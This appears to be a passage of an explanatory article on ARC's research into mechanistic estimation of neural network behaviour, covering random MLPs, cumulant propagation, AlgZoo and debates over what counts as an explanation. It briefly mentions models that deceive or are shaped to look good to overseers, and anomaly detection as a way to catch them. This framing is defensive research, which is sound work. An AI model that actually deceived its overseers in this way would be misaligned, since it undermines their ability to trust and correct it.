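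There also has to be a practical way to find useful advice. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm turns the same seed into advice in a comparable time. If both take equally long, producing an explained model takes twice as long as producing an unexplained one. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

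### Random half-spaces and other products

ARC's first problem under the new standard was about half-spaces. Each of k random directions in n-dimensional space defines a flat boundary through the origin, with a positive side and a negative side. The problem is to find the probability that a random point is on the positive side of every boundary. For two boundaries, assuming independence gives 1/4, which is correct if the directions are at right angles, but the probability is 1/3 if they are 60° apart. The same calculation gives the probability that a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros.

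We can write the answer as the average of a product with one factor for each direction. The factor is 1 if the point is on the positive side and 0 otherwise. ARC estimates the average as follows:

1. Start with the constant 1.
2. Multiply by the factor for the next direction.
3. Replace the result with the polynomial of low degree that fits it best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every direction, then calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

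In 100 dimensions, a budget of 10,000 runs allows degrees up to 2, and a budget of a million allows degrees up to 3. On average over random directions, the method is at least as accurate as sampling for similar effort. A similar method works for random logical formulas. ARC had no general solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution, or for directions chosen by training.

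ARC also lists the permanent of a random table of +1s and −1s among the problems it has solved, but this version is easy. The permanent of a 10 × 10 table is the sum of about 3.6 million products, each +1 or −1, and any two products are uncorrelated. Simply counting every unknown product as 0 is therefore better than assuming that the unknown products resemble the sampled ones. For a harder kind of random permanent, ARC's method still does worse than sampling.

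### Wide networks with random weights

The most developed result is for MLPs. Wu and colleagues use the same width n for the input, every hidden layer and the output. They draw the weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs from a standard Gaussian. They want to estimate one particular network's average output over random inputs. If we also averaged over all possible weights, the answer would be 0, because each weight in the final layer is as likely to be negative as positive.

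With one hidden layer, we can calculate the average output exactly without running the network on any input. Suppose two hidden neurons each receive a sum with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of a standard Gaussian after a ReLU is 0.399. If the output multiplies the two activations by 0.8 and −0.3 and adds them, its average is (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.399, or about 0.2.

In deeper networks, the sums are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the method tracks cumulants up to some order K from layer to layer, approximating each ReLU by a polynomial. If K is 1, the cumulants are essentially the means, and if K is 2, they include the covariances.

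In a direct version of this method, the error stopped falling with width and the method did worse than random sampling. The covariance between two different neurons is typically no more than about 1/√n, so the terms the method ignores become negligible in a wide network. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, and neither do the errors in terms that repeat a neuron. The improved method calculates these terms separately. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number, which for K = 1 is the layer's total variance.

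Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, their fastest version reaches a given squared error in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. This holds when the target squared error is no larger than about 1/n². The guarantee holds on average over random weights, and only for networks that are wide enough, though the proof doesn't specify how wide. The proof doesn't cover ReLUs, which aren't polynomials. Wu and colleagues believe it can be extended to them, but for now the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

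The experiments covered widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and values of K from 1 to 4. Running each network on about 17 billion inputs gave the true averages. The table compares the best versions at width 256 with sampling that uses the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
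| 8 | Higher than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly, was only 1 to 10 times better than random sampling. Results for GELU and tanh activations were similar to those for ReLU.

The mechanistic method's error grows with depth, while the error of sampling doesn't. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mechanistic method's squared error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. If K is 3, doubling the number of layers would multiply this bound by eight, and doubling the width would divide it by eight. In narrow networks the mechanistic estimates are poor, and tracking more cumulants can make them worse. Nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep or very narrow random networks. The comparison counts arithmetic operations instead of running time. In the current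 code, a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time, so the method is often slower than sampling in practice.

ARC had worked on rare events before it adopted the new standard. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied mechanistic and non-mechanistic methods. One of their approaches, activation extrapolation, shares features with the method that Wu and colleagues later tested on random networks. For that later test, they replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that a neuron outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The network had width 256 and four hidden layers.

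The mechanistic method used about as many operations as 5,695 random runs. For probabilities around one in 570,000, its typical error was less than 30% of the true value. With the same number of operations, sampling has a 1% chance of producing such an event and a typical error of about 1,000%, compared with 100% for guessing 0. The method did better than every alternative tested for probabilities down to almost one in 57 million. This is the best evidence so far that a mechanistic estimate can be useful where sampling is not, though only for untrained networks.

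The method can also train a network, because its estimate changes smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues used it to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights are no longer random once training begins.

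ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have since launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on ARC's algorithms for random MLPs. The warm-up round used an eight-layer MLP, according to a participant who commented on *Returning to ARC*. This depth is a sensible choice because ARC's own method has trouble at around eight layers. A better algorithm for random networks would still not settle how to handle trained ones.

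### Networks with a trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into this layer are random, and only the weights from it to the output are trained. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because low-order cumulants matter most in a random network, but training can select weights that make higher-order cumulants larger.

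The proposed advice describes the network's output, before the final activation function, as a polynomial in the inputs. It lists the coefficients in tables, which fit within the length limit because the hidden layer is so wide. The estimator then has to add up an infinite series built from these tables. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, the estimator can do this by brute force. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but partial progress towards an efficient method for less extreme widths.

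Even a complete solution would cover only a narrow case, since most networks have more layers and training changes all of them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which an ARC researcher gives his own view, not the organisation's, says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which advice has to point out structure. He writes that good small examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

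### AlgZoo

ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of such small examples, in January 2026. Its networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent neural networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a few hidden activations with the same weights at each step.

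| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC found weights that solve this case perfectly. After reading x₀ and x₁, the two hidden activations are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)

h₂ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

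The score for the first position is h₁ − h₂, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second is the negative of that. For the list 3, 5 the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network does almost the same thing. For some inputs, it multiplies the two numbers by factors that differ by about one part in 2,048 before comparing them, so it makes a mistake only when the numbers are almost equal. ARC uses the angle between the correct boundary and the network's boundary to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to measure such a rare error. ARC also counts only about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation, which is plausibly no more than the amount of optimisation that produced the weights.

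This analysis checks each region of possible inputs separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between the regions and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The 432-parameter network has too many regions for this approach.

ARC has worked out what some of that network's 16 hidden neurons do. After some rescaling, one approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds it. After the network reads 3, 1 and 5, for example, their values would be about 3 and 2. A third approximately calculates the largest number so far minus the latest number. Two more do the same but leave one position out when finding the largest number. This is useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left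 out, and it then becomes the second-largest. ARC used the idea to build its own network with 22 hidden neurons, which is 99% accurate.

But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC hasn't matched them to parts of the network it built. It also hasn't worked out how the errors in its approximations add up. This understanding of the network doesn't meet ARC's standard, even though it might feel largely complete, because nobody has turned it into a competitive estimate of the 95.3% accuracy.

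ARC has made this estimate an open challenge. At this accuracy, an estimate from 10,000 random runs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, and a mechanistic method would have to match that with the same computation. It would also have to do so on average over copies of the network with noise added to the weights, because a single estimate could be right by luck. For most of the larger AlgZoo models, ARC would consider such a method a major research breakthrough. Christiano said in the August 2026 discussion of *Returning to ARC* that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us".

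A commenter replied that they had already done it. According to the commenter's AI-written summary, a tool calculates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights, and the network makes mistakes only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close together. The code is in a private repository, and nobody at ARC confirmed the claim in the discussion.

The summary reports an accuracy of 0.953019, exactly equal to the sampled accuracy. Sampling would need well over 100 billion runs to be reliable to six decimal places, so the exact match suggests that both numbers may come from the same sampled inputs. In that case, the tool would be classifying mistakes found by sampling, not deriving their frequency from the weights.

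### Is a good estimate an explanation?

An estimator could also beat sampling without revealing any mechanism. Suppose someone trained a large network on millions of random MLPs to predict their average outputs from their weights. The network might be fast and accurate on new MLPs, but nobody would learn why the averages have the values they do. Only the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic excludes this case, and that requirement has no formal definition. Researchers can therefore measure an estimate's accuracy and the compute it uses, but must judge informally whether it explains anything.

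*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives ARC's most detailed answer so far. Its rule is never to assume that an object's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour, whether the object is the model, one of its parts, or anything built from them. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, we cannot conclude that they are correlated in general. The network trained on millions of MLPs seems to break this rule, because it relies on new MLPs resembling the ones it was trained on.

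The researcher adds that a mechanistic method should break a model into simple, independent pieces. Deception would come from how neurons interact, so examining them one at a time isn't enough. He admits that readers won't fully grasp the concept. The rule is clear enough to reject some methods, but people could still disagree about borderline cases.

Advice can also improve an estimate without giving a reason. Suppose training tries many random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. An explaining algorithm that follows the search can report that the average is unusually high, but there may be no structure behind it. ARC allows the advice to include this claim and the estimator to rely on it without checking. Checking might multiply the estimator's running time by the length of the weights, and ARC doesn't expect the estimator to have that much time. Allowing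 this is defensible if we count the selection process as part of the explanation, but it means an accurate estimate may depend on a claim the estimator can't derive from the weights.

The successes so far have a more basic limitation, which is that they involve no learned structure. All the parameters in the half-space, formula, permanent and random MLP problems are random, so there is also no advice. Accurate estimates on these problems confirm that the default assumptions suit random systems, but they don't test whether explaining learned structure improves an estimate, which is what the principle is about. ARC needs to solve the random case anyway, because training starts from random weights, but only trained networks such as those in AlgZoo can test whether such explanations help.

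ARC currently guesses that advice should be a kind of compression that describes trained weights as a typical random draw from some more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks apply again. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without human data. A short program with the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce AlphaZero's weights, but only by repeating the whole training process. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before. The researcher describes this part of the agenda as full of "half-baked thoughts".

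Christiano's own standard requires more than one accurate average. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he says that an explanation of a chess program should predict how often the program beats another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. The explanation should also answer other questions that would be easy for someone who understood the program, such as which positions violate the assumptions behind its success. This second requirement makes it harder to pass with a trick that works for only one quantity. The random contexts in the matching sampling principle serve a similar purpose, but they may miss the positions that make a program fail if those positions are rare.

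For models trained on real data, ARC would still learn about the source of the data from samples. ARC argues that training may have shaped the model to look good to us, but that nothing has shaped the source that way unless somebody has tampered with the data.

This can also save samples. Suppose the inputs come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, and we want to know how often an input exceeds 2. We could count how many samples exceed 2, or use the samples to estimate the mean and then calculate the probability. With many samples, the second method's squared error is about eight times smaller, and for a threshold of 4 it is about 1,800 times smaller. But the calculation assumes the inputs are Gaussian, and for rare events even a small departure from that shape could make the answer badly wrong.

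The new standard also doesn't address mechanistic anomaly detection, the problem of telling whether a particular output occurred for the usual reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody has turned this problem into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Its author can't say how the detection would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC could explain it. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while they try to explain why models perform well on average.
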